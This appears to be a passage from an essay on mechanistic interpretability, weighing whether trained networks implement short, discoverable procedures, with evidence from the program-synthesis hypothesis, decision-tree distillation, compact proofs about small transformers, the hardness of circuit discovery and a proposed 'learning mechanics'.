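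Only the first half of the principle is a tautology, although they call the whole principle one. A smaller set of solutions needn't be more uniform. If we place ten solutions along a line and remove the middle eight, the remaining two are as far apart as any were before. To find out whether hard tasks make networks alike, researchers have to compare networks, as Cao and Yamins do with deep networks and monkey brains.

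This kind of explanation is already useful for Go. Wu explains KataGo's trouble with rings in terms of its architecture and training games. Tseng and colleagues could test the first part of this explanation by changing the architecture, without reading any weights.

A network's task, architecture and learning rule can't explain everything about how it works. Morrison's 100 networks shared all three, yet they didn't all seem to use the same algorithm. A bank that explained its fraud network by these three things would also have to give every customer the same explanation, whatever they had bought.

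### Does training favor short procedures?

Some researchers are more hopeful because they think that training tends to find short procedures built from reusable parts. This is the program-synthesis hypothesis. It takes its inspiration from a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which considers every program that fits the data and gives each one a weight of

2^(−length in bits)

A program of 20 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 30 bits. No computer can carry out the full method, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. The hypothesis is that gradient descent achieves something similar with a manageable amount of computation.

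The clearest evidence comes from networks that first memorize the answers to modular addition problems and then switch to a general method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's description length typically falls during this switch. But modular addition can be done by a short method, and in the experiment described earlier the switch depended on a penalty on large weights or a similar penalty.

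A second piece of evidence comes from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a unit that responds to cars and draws on units in an earlier layer that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The network also uses the same simple detectors for many kinds of object. This is good evidence of reusable parts, but a procedure built from them can still be extremely long. For example, a modern operating system consists almost entirely of reusable parts, but no single person has read all of one.

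Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained image networks on photographs with random labels. The networks memorized the labels almost perfectly, although networks of the same design generalize well when the labels are real. These results don't establish that training finds a short program if the data have one and falls back on a long one if they don't, as supporters of the hypothesis say, because a far simpler method that never finds a short program would behave the same way. A program that stores all the training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one would also reproduce random labels perfectly, and would do better than chance on new images only if the labels were real.

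Other findings count against the hypothesis, or at least a strong version of it. Language models seem to do arithmetic partly with many narrow heuristics, and KataGo's extra training on rings seems to have added exceptions instead of the general rule.

It is also unclear what it means for a set of weights to contain one program rather than another. As shown earlier, changing the last weight of the counting network from −2 to −1 makes it compute something other than XOR. If we change that weight gradually, the output when both inputs are on rises steadily from 0 to 1, passing one half at −1.5, so there is no natural point at which the first program ends and the second begins.

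Supporters can reply that messy-looking internals don't prove there is no program. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running old video games. The methods revealed little about how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. Researchers may be studying networks at a similarly unhelpful level of detail.

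Even if the hypothesis is true, people might not be able to understand the programs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalize. The paper describes this conjecture as implicit in interpretability research and central to it. So far, the support for it comes mainly from small networks.

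### Turning a network into a tree

Researchers can test how short a description of a network can be by writing one and measuring how much accuracy it loses. They have tried this with decision trees since the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN method (1996) feeds a trained network many inputs, including invented ones, and grows a tree to reproduce its answers. Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network.

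*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes training a decision tree to imitate a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network recognized 99.2% of new digits correctly. A tree with eight levels of decisions reached 94.5% when trained on the correct answers and 96.8% when trained to imitate the network, which made up about half the difference. But each decision in the tree uses a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, so its 255 decisions contain about 200,000 weights. Lillicrap and Kording cite this work as a sign that even networks for such an easy task are hard to compress into a readable form.

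The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a network detects whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. The instruction "count the inputs that are on and check whether the total is odd" fully describes how to do this. A decision tree that checks one input at a time needs a separate ending for each of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) combinations of inputs, because changing any single input changes the answer. A huge tree is therefore weak evidence that a network's procedure is long.

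### Shorter proofs for better understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between length and accuracy more strictly in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

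The researchers first found that each network gives larger numbers a larger share of its attention, then copies the number with the largest share to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4. In the list 3, 62, 10, 60, the number 62 therefore gets about 12 times the share of 60, and 92% of the total.

They then used this account to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level. Without the account, a proof requires running the network on every list. In a shorter proof, the researchers treat the attention and the copying as separate parts, so they can check only lists with at most three different numbers and draw conclusions about the rest. In the shortest proofs, they replace parts of the network with simple patterns and assume the worst case for whatever the patterns leave out.

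| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.07 billion |
| Treat the parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use the whole account | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it can account for is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but can account for 25 points less than the second. The networks themselves are equally accurate throughout.

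Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A convincing explanation that leaves out something important will produce a weak guarantee.

The main obstacle is what the researchers call structureless noise. Suppose a description leaves out 100 small effects, each of which may change a result by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's weight tables separately, the worst case was so much larger than the real error that the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short, readable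 reason why such errors stay small. So a network could follow a simple procedure with thousands of small deviations that do no harm, even though nobody can briefly explain why they don't.

This was one layer of attention on a toy task, and the researchers couldn't find a much shorter way to handle the copying. They suggest that arguments about the typical case might work better than worst-case arguments in larger networks.

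### A short circuit that nobody can find

A network might also have a short procedure that nobody can find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) observes that many proposed uses of interpretability depend on finding circuits in trained networks. Researchers hope these circuits are small.

Finding a circuit is hard because there are so many candidates. A network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of units, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. Some problems with this many candidates have shortcuts, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of circuit finding don't, under standard assumptions in computer science. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had reported that this difficulty remains even if researchers overcome the other obstacles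 to studying a network. They also proved that settling for an approximate answer doesn't avoid it.

These worst-case results rule out a method that works quickly on every possible network, but trained networks may be easier than most. Researchers have found small circuits in several of them, especially in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently. Still, anyone who expects faster computers to make circuit finding routine for networks of any size must explain why trained networks avoid the worst case.

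### A physics of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose to understand networks without describing each one's procedure. They think a theory they call learning mechanics is already taking shape. It would use mathematics to predict broad statistics of training, such as how a network's loss falls as the network grows or how its internal representations develop. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, since researchers can already measure every weight and activation. A useful theory would leave out most of that detail.

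Physicists treat gases this way, predicting the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following any of its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that this would work for brains, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that reaches back to the animal's birth. But they were objecting to short descriptions meant to perform the task themselves, which Simon and colleagues don't need. For example, a formula could predict how many photographs a network will get wrong without being able to recognize any of them.

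People who want mechanisms can reply that such a formula doesn't answer their question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as the search for explanations that give the causes of a particular network's behavior and that experiments could prove false. The two XOR networks have the same loss on the four training inputs, so a theory of loss could be right about both without distinguishing between them.

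Simon and colleagues don't dispute this. They expect learning mechanics to relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology, with each helping the other. Some parts of an organism exist only because of its particular history, and no physical law would have predicted them. Much of what a fraud network has learned about individual merchants probably also depends on its particular history and couldn't be predicted from general laws.
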